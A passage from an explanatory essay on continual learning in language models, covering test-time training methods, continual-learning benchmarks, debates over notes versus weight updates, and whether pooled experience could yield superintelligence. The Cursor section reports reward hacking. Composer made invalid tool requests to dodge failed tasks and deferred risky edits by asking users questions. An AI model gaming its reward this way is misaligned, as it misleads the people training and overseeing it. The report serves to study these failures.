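| One pass key | 79.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One long identification code | 40.8% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 42.4% |
| The right line among several similar ones | 61.4% | 8.2% | 14.8% | 60.8% |
| Answers to several queries | 29.8% | 9.4% | 14.2% | 30.6% |

Titans and Hope fall furthest behind the transformer at finding the right line among similar ones, as in the foundry and mill example. The transformer also did better at picking out details from shorter documents, scoring 67.3% against Hope's 41.9% on one test. Hope-Attention loses almost nothing on any of these tasks because it keeps full attention, but it also keeps the growing cache.

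*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that Hope answered more than 90% of questions correctly at a length of 10 million tokens on BABILong, a test of reasoning about facts scattered through a text. But Behrouz and colleagues had trained it specifically for this test, and they warn that small models, including Hope, can do much worse without such training. They also write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, since a network of limited size has to lose something to make room for new information.

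### Learning by predicting the text

Titans trains its memory to recall values, which is only indirectly related to writing good text. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, have the model practise its actual job on the text it is reading. Their method, TTT-E2E, works like this:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens, using attention that reaches back only 8,000 tokens.
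2. At each position, it predicts the next token, and the program compares the prediction with the token that actually follows.
3. The program averages the gradients of these errors and makes one change to the feedforward blocks in the last quarter of the network.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the changed weights.

In symbols, with *b* tokens per step,

*W*ᵢ = *W*ᵢ₋₁ − (*η*/*b*) Σ ∇*ℓ*ₜ(*W*ᵢ₋₁)

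Here *W*ᵢ are the fast weights after step *i*, *η* is the step size (not the momentum, as in Titans), and *ℓ*ₜ is the error in predicting token *t*. The sum runs over the *b* tokens just read. Each block that changes also has a second feedforward part that stays frozen, which protects what the model learned in its original training.

Doing this to an ordinary model helps little, and it barely improved predictions in a small trial with attention removed. The method works because the original training prepares the model for it. For each training text, the program runs all the updates, measures the prediction error along the way, and then adjusts the starting weights to lower that error. The model can then learn a lot from a few updates. In the same trial, a model trained this way did almost as well as one with full attention.

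Tandon and colleagues trained models with 125 million to three billion weights, the largest on 164 billion tokens. The largest model predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention at every context length up to 128,000 tokens, and at 128,000 it read 2.7 times as fast. NVIDIA's *Reimagining LLM Memory* reports a 35-fold speedup at two million tokens.

Better prediction doesn't mean better memory, however. Most of the lead over full attention comes from early in the text, and some of it is there before the first update. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the starting weights only have to suit the next stretch of text, because later updates will take care of the rest. When they hid a number in the text, the updates were no help in finding it:

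| | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 99% | 100% | 86% |
| Attention to the last 8,000 tokens only | 100% | 28% | 5% |
| TTT-E2E | 99% | 28% | 5% |
| Share of the text within reach of the short attention | 100% | 25% | 6% |

The TTT-E2E scores are roughly what we would expect if the model found the number only when attention could still reach it. A number in unrelated text doesn't help predict what comes next, so compression drops it. The model might retain the foundry's invoicing rule better if invoices kept coming up, but it would probably lose a promise made once to an auditor, just as it lost the hidden number. In its post, NVIDIA compares the method to a brain and a searchable archive to a notepad, and expects that people will still need the notepad for details.

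The preparation also took 3.4 times as long as ordinary training on texts of 8,000 tokens, the length at which developers usually spend most of their training compute. When TTT-E2E writes a long answer, it also trains on its own words. The text stayed reasonable in a limited check on 8,000-token continuations, but an agent that had just made a mistake would be training on that mistake.

### Fitting fast weights to existing models

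Training a large model from scratch around an unproven design is expensive and may fail, so recent work tries to add fast weights to finished models. Every modern transformer has feedforward blocks, and *In-Place Test-Time Training* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the last matrix in some of them as fast weights. After each chunk of text, the program adds a correction to these matrices that links the internal activity at each token to information about the token that follows. If "foundry" came before "shipping" in January, the update makes "shipping" more likely after the next "foundry". After some further training, this method improved Qwen3-4B's performance on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

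Other papers have since varied what the fast weights learn and when. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) trains them to predict the model's own internal state at the next position, which contains more context than the next word. *Select-TTT* (October 2026) makes the updates selective, and *Titan-Llama* (October 2026) attaches a Titans memory to existing models and fills it while they read their prompt.

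The largest tests described here of designs with a trainable network as memory are still small. TTT-E2E reached three billion weights from scratch, and Hope-Attention reached eight billion by conversion. Simple linear memories have been tested in larger models. Tandon and colleagues point out that the Chinese company Moonshot tested one of them, Gated DeltaNet, at large scale in its Kimi Linear model. Gated DeltaNet adds decay to a rule like the one in the foundry and mill example. If a linear memory counts as fast weights, then large models already change some of their weights while reading.

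No frontier model is known to use Titans, Hope or TTT-E2E. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026) stated that none could learn by changing its weights during use, though Google's Jeff Dean had said a future Gemini might include Titans. Companies rarely publish the full design of their best models, so one of them could have adopted this kind of memory without outsiders knowing.

### What happens when the session ends

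In normal use, the program discards the changed weights along with the context and starts the next text from the original ones. *Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, counts test-time training as a kind of in-context learning, even though weights change, because what the model learned "does not persist once the current context is removed". For the bookkeeping assistant, test-time training would serve the same purpose as a longer context window. In February the assistant would know no more about the foundry than a model with frozen weights.

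A program could instead save the changed weights and load them next time. This would be consolidation into weights, with the learning already done when the session ends. Saving the weights is easy, because in a TTT-E2E model with 760 million weights, only 88 million change, and they take up 176 MB at two bytes each. Running the model is harder, because providers keep costs down by answering many users at once with the same weights, and saved changes would give every user a different model. Titans would need a separate memory for each user, while Hope can change almost all of its weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that continual learning will first be used where many people share an update, such as at a company that pays for a model trained continually on its own code and documents.

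The saved weights might not still hold anything useful after months. With the Titans rule, if *α* averaged 0.001 per token, half of a memory would be gone after about 700 tokens. To keep half of a remark from January until the end of June, some 7.2 million tokens later, *α* would have to average about one ten-millionth. The model can lower *α* when needed, but only if its training included texts that rewarded remembering for that long. With so little decay, the main danger would be interference from later suppliers. And if the foundry's rule were lost or distorted, nobody could fix it by editing a line in the saved weights, as they could in a note.

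Some evidence suggests that keeping the changes can help. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's control system continued learning from video of its workstation, and it improved much more when the researchers did not reset it. But a robot at one workstation sees much the same scene all day. The main experiments with Titans, Hope and TTT-E2E don't test whether a language model can save its fast weights after one job, load them for a different job weeks later, and do better as a result.

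## Are long contexts and notes enough, or must the weights change?

Companies can already give a frozen model a long context, good notes and a search tool. Changing the weights for each customer costs more and can damage what the model already knows, so it is worth doing only if the model learns something it couldn't learn from text in its context. Researchers disagree about how much ordinary work depends on that kind of learning. Part of the dispute is about how to measure learning, since an agent can score well on a long series of tasks without learning anything along the way.

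### Telling learning from ability

If the bookkeeping assistant reconciles the June accounts well, it may have learned from the previous five months, or it may have been good at reconciliation from the start. To find out, a tester can run the same model through the same series of tasks twice, once with everything it has kept from earlier tasks and once with its memory wiped before each task. The difference between the two scores is the gain. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, also divide the gain by the room for improvement:

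normalised gain = (score with history − score without) / (highest possible score − score without)

An assistant that gets 60 of 100 entries right without its history and 70 with it has a normalised gain of 25%. A stronger assistant that goes from 90 to 92.5 has the same normalised gain.

An agent that improves on the next task could still lose that improvement a week later. The survey *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) therefore sets three further requirements for claiming continual learning. The improvement should survive delay and unrelated work (retention), it should help with tasks beyond the remembered ones (transfer), and the agent should be able to revise it when the world changes.

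The tasks must also have something in common, or there is nothing to learn. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares "compositional" streams of tasks, in which later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or workflows from earlier ones, with "naive" streams, which don't guarantee this. It tests several designs of text memory on coding, research and reasoning tasks. The compositional streams separated good designs from bad ones more clearly than the naive streams, which hardly did so. On naive streams and on new tasks set aside for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A listing of results for the benchmark includes 66.7% accuracy on a compositional coding stream and 44.5% on a naive one, but the streams may differ in difficulty, so these scores don't show how much an agent learned without a run with an empty memory for comparison.

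*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has no matched run with memory reset before each task, which the paper acknowledges would be needed to measure the contribution of retained knowledge. The exam has 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed the first level in 86% of tasks but all five in only 23%, even with feedback and a second try. This drop need not reflect a failure to learn, because an agent that neither learned nor forgot anything, and passed three quarters of the levels it reached, would complete all five about 24% of the time.

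### Continual Learning Bench

Asawa and colleagues designed their tasks around facts and patterns that a model can't know from training. In the database task, which Anthropic also used in its memory experiments, the tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics and dollars for everything else. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, so some of what the agent learned becomes false. Two or three experts in the field reviewed each task.

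| Task | Problems in sequence | What the agent can learn | Gain of the top-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing a codebase | 19 | How the code is organised | Minimal |
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Clear |
| Estimating patient survival | 20 | How different studies define and code their variables | Minimal |
| Querying a database | 40 | Table names and data formats | Clear, mainly because runs without history often score zero |
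| Playing poker | 120 | The weaknesses of a fixed opponent | Minimal |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 | Growth patterns of individual stores | Clear |

The top-ranked system was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, the public leaderboard, listed twelve systems in late November 2026. These are seven of them:

| How the system remembers | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
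|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 22.4% | $18 |
| Whole history in context | GPT-5.4 | 18.9% | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, which maintains a "playbook" | GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | $63 |

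The best systems achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems. The results support this fairly well for Sonnet 4.6, but with GPT-5.4 the difference between Mem0 and the whole history is well within the margin of error.

The benchmark also splits the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after the environment changes, when the agent can rely only on older knowledge. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, as the agent adapts. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable, while Claude Code and the systems with their whole history in context adapted fastest. GPT-5.4 with its whole history had almost no stability gain. Agents often formed a wrong belief early and kept it after feedback showed it was wrong.

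The leaderboard has no models newer than spring 2026, so a quarter probably understates what current systems can do. If the highest possible reward is 1, the scores Anthropic reported for Opus 5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the database task are normalised gains of 53% to 59%, compared with 43.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. However, the set-ups differ, and the database task is one of those where experience helps most. There is also no human score for comparison, although Snorkel AI is working on one.

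None of the twelve systems changes its weights, so the benchmark can measure how far text-based memory falls short, but it can't show whether training the weights would do better.

### A faster start and the same finish

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026), Qin, Deng and colleagues tested newer models on work closer to research. They gave five agents sequences of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting traffic on different road networks. Each agent had 30 minutes per problem to write code, run experiments and choose a final solution. In one condition its session and files carried over from problem to problem, and in the other it started afresh each time.

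| Agent's model | Final score without history (out of 100) | Change with history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.5 | −0.8 |
| Opus 5 | 79.9 | −0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 73.1 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.9 | +0.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3 | +7.6 |

History made every agent faster. A quarter of the way through the time limit, agents with history led those without it by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2. Most of the advantage came from reaching a first working solution sooner, by about nine minutes for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6. When Qin and colleagues compared only the progress after that solution, no agent did better with its history, so there was no sign that the agents had become better researchers as well as learning how to get started.

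In a second experiment, every problem began with a new session, and the agent received only written cards with lessons from earlier problems. Some agents instead received cards from an unrelated series. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the irrelevant cards improved the final result about as much as the relevant ones, so part of the benefit may come from general advice on how to run experiments. Very specific cards could also hurt results. In one case, they kept Sonnet using a weaker type of forecasting model.

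These results need some caution because each comparison rests on a single pair of runs, apart from three repetitions with GPT-5.6 Sol. Five problems at 30 minutes each is also little practice, and a person wouldn't become a much better researcher from it either.

### The saxophone argument

In a 2025 essay, Patel uses an imagined saxophone lesson to argue that notes aren't enough. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never touched a saxophone, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel thinks no amount of refinement would make the notes good enough. He strengthened the claim in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), arguing that even an endless line of students couldn't produce a text that lets the next one play well at the first attempt, because at some point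 the experience has to get into the brain. He expects the same to be true of much that AI systems would have to learn in a workplace.

In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies to the original essay that a model can read hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, search through far more, write its own tools, and call copies of itself with different instructions for different steps. The teacher can also send in the same student, in the same state, as often as necessary. Mowshowitz is confident that, with enough attempts, he could write a program that makes a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly.

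The robot would put the skill into a program and leave the student as unskilled as before. An employer may not mind, because if the bookkeeping assistant writes a script that matches bank entries to invoices, the firm gets faster reconciliations even though the model has learned nothing. But someone has to be able to state the script's rules, which is feasible for matching amounts and much harder for judging whether a supplier's explanation of a missing payment is plausible.

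The analogy also depends on how much of a beginner the model is. Notes can only help a model use abilities that its weights already support. The student starts without the ability, and no text can supply it. A model that has read a large share of the world's writing about accounting is less of a beginner when it starts at a new firm. Patel's argument should therefore be strongest for work unlike anything in the training data.

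HunterJay's essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* frames this distinction as one between information and intelligence. Notes supply the information specific to a job. Real gains in intelligence have to wait for the next model, but a new one arrives every few months and can use its predecessor's notes. HunterJay argues that people need to store experience in long-term memory because their working memory holds only about ten items, whereas a model's context is vastly larger. Notes would fail only if an assistant needed several books' worth of information in its context at once, and that amount grew faster than context windows do. Future models would also have to be unable to compress the notes or move them into files for later lookup.

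Qin and colleagues' results fit this view. Sonnet 4.6 scored 77.9 using its history, below the 79.9 that Opus 5 scored without any. On those problems, replacing the model helped slightly more than letting the old one accumulate experience.

The heads of AI companies have disagreed too. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, went on Patel's podcast in late 2025 and sided with him. That August, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said there was some evidence that continual learning was less difficult than it seemed. His remark doesn't settle whether weights must change, since the problem could be easier because longer contexts are enough. HunterJay mentions that Amodei had also discussed using long contexts and notes with Patel. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic,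 went further than Amodei and predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Notes became much better that year, but learning in the weights of leading models is still mostly at the research stage.

### Facts and preferences

Text has clear advantages over weights for storing facts. A note can state the foundry's dating rule exactly, with its source, and anyone can correct it. Using a fact when nobody asks for it is harder. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* argues that existing tests neglect this, because they don't show whether a system can combine a new fact with older knowledge, bring it up when a question only hints at it, or recognise what it doesn't know. Training facts into the weights doesn't automatically solve the problem, since models in the consolidation experiments were also much better at stating new facts than at drawing inferences from them.

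Patel's own complaint about writing with a model was about preferences. Mowshowitz suggests giving the model Patel's earlier corrections at the start of each session. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks some ordinary extra training would fix Patel's podcasting tasks. Either remedy might work, and the tests aren't good enough to choose between them. *MEMPROBE* tested five memory systems on work for simulated users. Agents completed nearly all the tasks even without a memory, yet the memory systems preserved only about 60% of the facts about the user. An agent that forgets its users would therefore score almost as high on a test that counts completed tasks as one that remembers them.

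### Procedures

The benchmarks are most informative about procedures, such as the steps for closing a month's accounts. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks in each of five fields, including law, finance and healthcare. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise a "skill", a document of reusable instructions. In 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, agents did better working through the tasks in sequence than starting afresh on each one.

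They then tested whether the written skills were responsible, using two models in three fields. The average scores across the six combinations were 46.5% without any history, 56.9% with past tasks and feedback left in the context, and 56.8% with a maintained library of skills. Explicit skills helped more when the output had to be exact or a procedure recurred, while the plain history often did better on open-ended questions. GPT-4o, the weakest of the three models, wrote more skills than the others but reused them less.

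Other tests also find that text can store procedures. *SCLATE* (2026) compared ten models over 346 rounds of work, and every memory system beat having no memory. No system was best for all models, and adding one to the agent's built-in notes worsened results in 11 of 50 cases. Interference between tasks is one likely reason. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent that repaired code kept only instructions that had passed a test. When it stored them separately for each type of repair, its average score rose from 0.713 to 0.816. In another set of trials, an agent with one shared memory did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. Sorting the notes can thus prevent some of the interference without changing the weights.

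### Practised skill

The saxophone argument depends on skill that people can't fully put into words, and no good test of such skill exists for language models. The poker task doesn't qualify, because a player could write down the weaknesses of a fixed opponent. Qin and colleagues come closer by asking whether agents improve after their first solution, but their sequences are too short for much practice.

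Records of practice also take up a lot of space. Epoch AI estimates that even a window of 10 million tokens would hold only about six hours of work if the assistant's skill depended on what it saw on the screen.

A fair test would give two copies of a model the same months of work. One would write notes and the other would train its weights, with the same amount of computation, and both would then face new cases without help. The closest result so far comes from the household game in the consolidation experiments, where training the weights worked better than a text summary, though perhaps only because the training used better material.

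Greenblatt suggests why training might eventually work for this kind of skill. People at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust after very few examples. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but Greenblatt sees these as differences of degree and thinks AI systems are improving on both. If so, practised skill may require changes to the weights, and a single job may still provide too few examples for today's training methods.

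### New concepts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises a different objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*. Language models get much of their ability by imitating human writing. Byrnes argues that this imitation doesn't give them the open-ended learning people use to build whole new fields of knowledge, and that a model with fixed weights can't build such a field in its context alone.

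Suppose a model had learned only from texts written before merchants invented double-entry bookkeeping. It could probably follow an explanation of debits and credits in its context. To develop modern accounting, it would have to invent ideas such as depreciation and group accounts, each relying on fluent use of the earlier ones. A human accountant no longer has to think about what a debit is, but with its weights fixed, the model would have to work from a growing set of written definitions every time.

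One reader of Byrnes's essay replied with the example of an agent that saves the user's favourite colour in a database. Its weights never change, but training has taught it to look things up, so it can retrieve the colour whenever someone asks. This is a good answer for facts like a favourite colour, which fit into concepts the model already has, but Byrnes is concerned with cases where the concepts are missing.

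Testing this would require a model whose training data ends before some field existed, a long period of independent work, and a comparison with a copy that trains on its own discoveries. None of the benchmarks above does this. In them, agents look for patterns in a database or a set of sales figures, using concepts that any current model already has.

### Mathematics and software in 2026

AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics in 2026, some of them famous. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, the models' weights did not change during use. High-level original research is therefore possible without continual learning in the weights, which counts against any claim that a model with fixed weights can only repeat what it has read.

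It counts less against Byrnes. An open problem is stated precisely in terms mathematicians have used for years, and the model's training covered the surrounding literature. Any new ideas the model needs may fit in one context, and a proof can be checked as soon as it is finished. Founding a new branch of mathematics would take many such steps, each building on the last. Developers had also trained these models heavily on mathematics beforehand, so much of the practice that Patel considers necessary had already gone into the weights. A model can also be trained during the attempt, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was when it trained on variations of each problem it was working on from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

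Long software projects are closer to ordinary employment. *From Memory to Guide* (2026) describes 78 programming runs that lasted more than four hours on average, the longest over twelve. On four tasks with especially long runs, a system that gave the agent relevant procedures from memory raised the share of passed checks from 29.9% to 37.1% and cut the main agent's token use by 32%. Text memory therefore still helps after many hours of work, although most checks failed even with it.

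Software also suits frozen models unusually well. As with Holloran's agent, the project itself contains most of what a newcomer needs to know, and an agent can run the tests to check whether it has understood the code. Projects whose requirements keep changing are harder. SlopCode Bench, also hosted by Snorkel AI, tests agents on such projects. The best score is 32%, and GPT-6 Astra scores no higher than the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

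The bookkeeping assistant has fewer of these advantages. Much of what it needs to know about the firm isn't in any file, and it may not find out about a mistake until the audit. But on-the-job learning is probably a modest share of what makes a human employee useful. Mowshowitz cites an estimate by Claude Opus that people spend one hour learning for every two hours of work, and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. If this is roughly right, slightly more than half of human learning happens before or outside the job, and a model's training can replace that part. Good notes could then cover much of the rest, and the reason to change the weights would be to give the model the judgement that an experienced bookkeeper has but can't explain.

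## Would pooling experience from many copies soon produce superintelligence?

A skilled bookkeeper can train a few successors, but most of what thirty years of practice taught is lost when the bookkeeper retires. A developer can run a million copies of one model and might be able to combine what all of them learn. In his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that an AI able to learn on the job "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly". His argument has four steps:

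1. A model learns on the job as well as a person does.
2. Copies of it go to work in every occupation.
3. The developer merges the copies' lessons into one system.
4. That system soon masters every job, even if nobody makes any further progress on algorithms.

Patel put the same argument to Ilya Sutskever on the Dwarkesh Podcast, adding that people can't merge their minds like this. Sutskever described a superintelligence at release as like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn programming or medicine.

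All of this depends on continual learning working. In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied that the end of 2028 was a better guess, mainly because AI would be speeding up AI research by then.

### How fast would a model have to learn?

Greenblatt also replied to Patel's essay, with an estimate of what efficient learning would be worth. A human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and Greenblatt expected developers to reach training runs of 10²⁷ operations soon:

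10²⁷ / (3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,300 lifetimes

If an AI system learned as much from each example as a person does and needed no more computation than a brain, one large training run would give a single system 3,300 lifetimes of learning. The developer could spread these over thousands of occupations or devote several hundred to medicine alone. The chips for such a run would already exist, so the developer would not have to wait for bigger data centres. Greenblatt therefore thinks that matching the best human learners with no more computation than a brain uses would almost immediately produce vastly superhuman AI.

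Progress would be slower only if models learned less from each example than people do, or used more computation on it. If human-level learning took 1,000 times as much computation as a brain uses, the same run would cover only about three lifetimes. The developer would then have to choose which occupations to use them for, and further progress would depend on more chips or on methods that need less computation.

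The brain estimate is rough, and the calculation covers only computation. A system also needs 3,300 lifetimes of ledgers, patients or customers to learn from. A developer can train on existing records quickly, but if the model has to try something and wait for the result, thousands of copies must work in parallel.

Today's models are far from human efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions. He puts the difference at close to a million-fold. Larger models learn more from the same data, but there is a limit to how much this helps. The usual formula for a model's prediction error, or loss, is

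loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

where *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. With the values from DeepMind's Chinchilla study (*α* = 0.34, *β* = 0.28), a model that divides its computation in the best way has a size term about 0.82 times as large as its data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. Its data term could then be 1.82 times as large for the same loss, which means it would need only 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 times, less data. Patel rounds this to ten.

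A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that people would do far worse than models at predicting the next token, so this loss isn't a fair measure of learning efficiency. The reader thinks models may even need less text than people to learn a new language from their context. That is a good reason to doubt the million-fold figure, but what a model learns in context lasts only as long as the session.

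Pooling could make up for much of this inefficiency. If a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a bookkeeper, a thousand copies can gather them in the same time, and the developer can spread the cost of training over billions of later sessions. This works for reconciling a bank statement, which every firm does, but not for the foundry's invoicing rule, which one finance director mentions once.

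### Would the copies get the experience they need?

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expects employers to take on an AI that learned like a person more readily than they hire people. A new copy could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and a firm that had tried one copy would know what to expect from the next. Sutskever expected strong pressure to deploy such systems and rapid economic growth, but he was less sure how fast this would happen. He said that the world is very big and that its parts move at different speeds.

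Even when a copy is given a job, its developer may not receive what the copy learns from it. *FederatedSkill* (2026) points out that session records often contain confidential spreadsheets or private information, which users can't safely send even to a server they trust. It proposes that users send only suggested changes to a shared library of instructions. This reduces the risk, although a suggested change could still reveal confidential information, such as how a firm prices its machine parts.

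In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who let them train on their sessions, and may refuse their best models to those who don't. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, thinks the holders of such data have more bargaining power than they realise, because for most jobs no usable record of the work exists elsewhere. Programmers have left behind huge amounts of code, which is the work itself, but the public record of negotiating a contract or running a company is mostly advice and commentary. Reed compares learning from it to learning chess from the commentary without the games.

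Simulations can't provide the missing experience if success depends on customer preferences that nobody knows in advance. Reed therefore agrees with Patel that broad capability has to come from work in the real economy, but expects this to be slow and expensive.

Real work often gives poor feedback too. A consultant may never find out whether the advice was any good. More bookkeeping assistants produce more audit results, but they don't make the first audit come sooner. Automatic grading is faster but less reliable. Reed mentions that human maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that AI graders accepted on SWE-Bench, a test of programming ability. If a million copies learned from such a grader, they would all learn to produce what it accepts, including where it is wrong.

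### What Cursor gained from its users

Cursor's programming models are the best real example of learning from pooled experience. The company started with Tab, a small model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

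0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect data from it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The model had mainly learned when not to interrupt.

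Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, which carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, producing billions of tokens.
2. Software turns their reactions into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, to catch any serious loss of ability.
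5. If it passes, Cursor releases it to users.

In a comparison with real users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are useful but small for so much experience. The feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues don't report how many updates produced the gains, so we can't use the five-hour update cycle to work out how fast the model learns. *AI 2027* imagined developers adding a round of training every week and eventually every day. Cursor already updates its model more often than that, and the model has not become superhuman.

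Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes the much larger improvement in a later version to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. Experience from users may have contributed, but Cursor doesn't list it among the main reasons.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first threw out examples with invalid tool requests, so the model learned to make such requests when it was likely to fail a task. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff found both problems and changed the reward. In programming, users typically react within an hour and monitoring can reveal such tricks quickly. In a job where results take a year, the same trick could spread through many updates before anyone noticed.

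### Merging what the copies learn

Cursor has one central model that learns from all users' sessions, whereas in Patel's argument the copies first learn different jobs and the developer then combines them. He concedes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that merging separately updated weights may be harder than updating one user's version, but he expects a solution in time. That solution would be algorithmic progress, so the claim that no further algorithmic progress is necessary holds only if merging already works by the time copies can learn on the job.

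There are three main ways to do it:

| Method | What each copy contributes | What the merged system can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Shared notes | Written lessons and programs | Skill that the copy can't put into words |
| Pooled training data | Records of its sessions | Details that appear in few records, and the current state of each job |
| Combined adapters | Its changes to the weights | Lessons that few copies learned |

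Sharing notes is the easiest way to pool experience with today's products. *SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated eight users over six days. During the day, agents carried out the users' tasks with a shared library of instructions. At night, another agent grouped the sessions by the instructions they had used. If the same instructions worked for one user and failed for another, comparing the sessions helped to show what the instructions lacked. The agent then proposed a revision, and the system tested the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day. The revision went out to all users only if it did better.

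Ma and colleagues report a significant improvement. They argue that the library can't get worse, because it accepts only improvements, but this holds only if the night's tasks are a fair sample of later ones. All the tasks came from one set of 60, so the experiment doesn't show whether lessons from one occupation help in another.

In *OpenKAGE*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) separated general lessons from private memories. Three agents explored separate copies of a world in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building. Each kept its own record of where its camps and mines were. Every two days, a program merged their written lessons and shared any working code unchanged. When two lessons conflicted, the program first checked whether they applied under different conditions, such as one by day and the other by night.

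With all four language models tested, the groups obtained obsidian, which takes advanced tools to mine. Their shared knowledge also helped a new group of agents that ran on a different model. An adapter couldn't be transferred this way, because it fits only the weights it was trained on. But the control agents in *OpenKAGE* had no lasting memory, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from sharing rather than from simply having a memory.

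The same approach could turn conflicting facts into a more useful lesson. If one assistant learns that the foundry dates its invoices by when it ships the goods, and another learns that a steel mill dates them by when it issues the invoice, the merged rule might be to ask every new supplier which date it uses. The rule would help a million firms, but each assistant would still need a note about its own suppliers.

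Pooled training data has a similar limit. nathom's *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* distinguishes a model's general understanding of the world from its knowledge of the current situation. Training the next model on successful sessions improves only the general understanding, so the auditor would still have to wait for the ledger.

The amount of material is another problem. If a million assistants each learned ten things a day, the developer would have ten million possible lessons every evening. Many would be duplicates, but the consolidation experiments that kept forgetting low involved only 50 facts. Beren Millidge, whom Patel cites, suggests letting specialised agents do the jobs and then training a "hive mind" model on large batches of what they learned. That would avoid millions of separate updates, but the developer would still have to decide which lessons were correct.

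Combining the weights directly is much cheaper than training on all the data. In the simplest method, each of *k* copies starts from the same weights *W* and learns a change Δ, and the program averages the changes:

*W*_merged = *W* + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₖ) / *k*

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, trained specialists in nine fields of mathematics, science and programming, and tested 10,866 merged models with up to 72 billion weights. The average prediction error followed a simple pattern:

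error = floor + *A* / (*k* + *b*)

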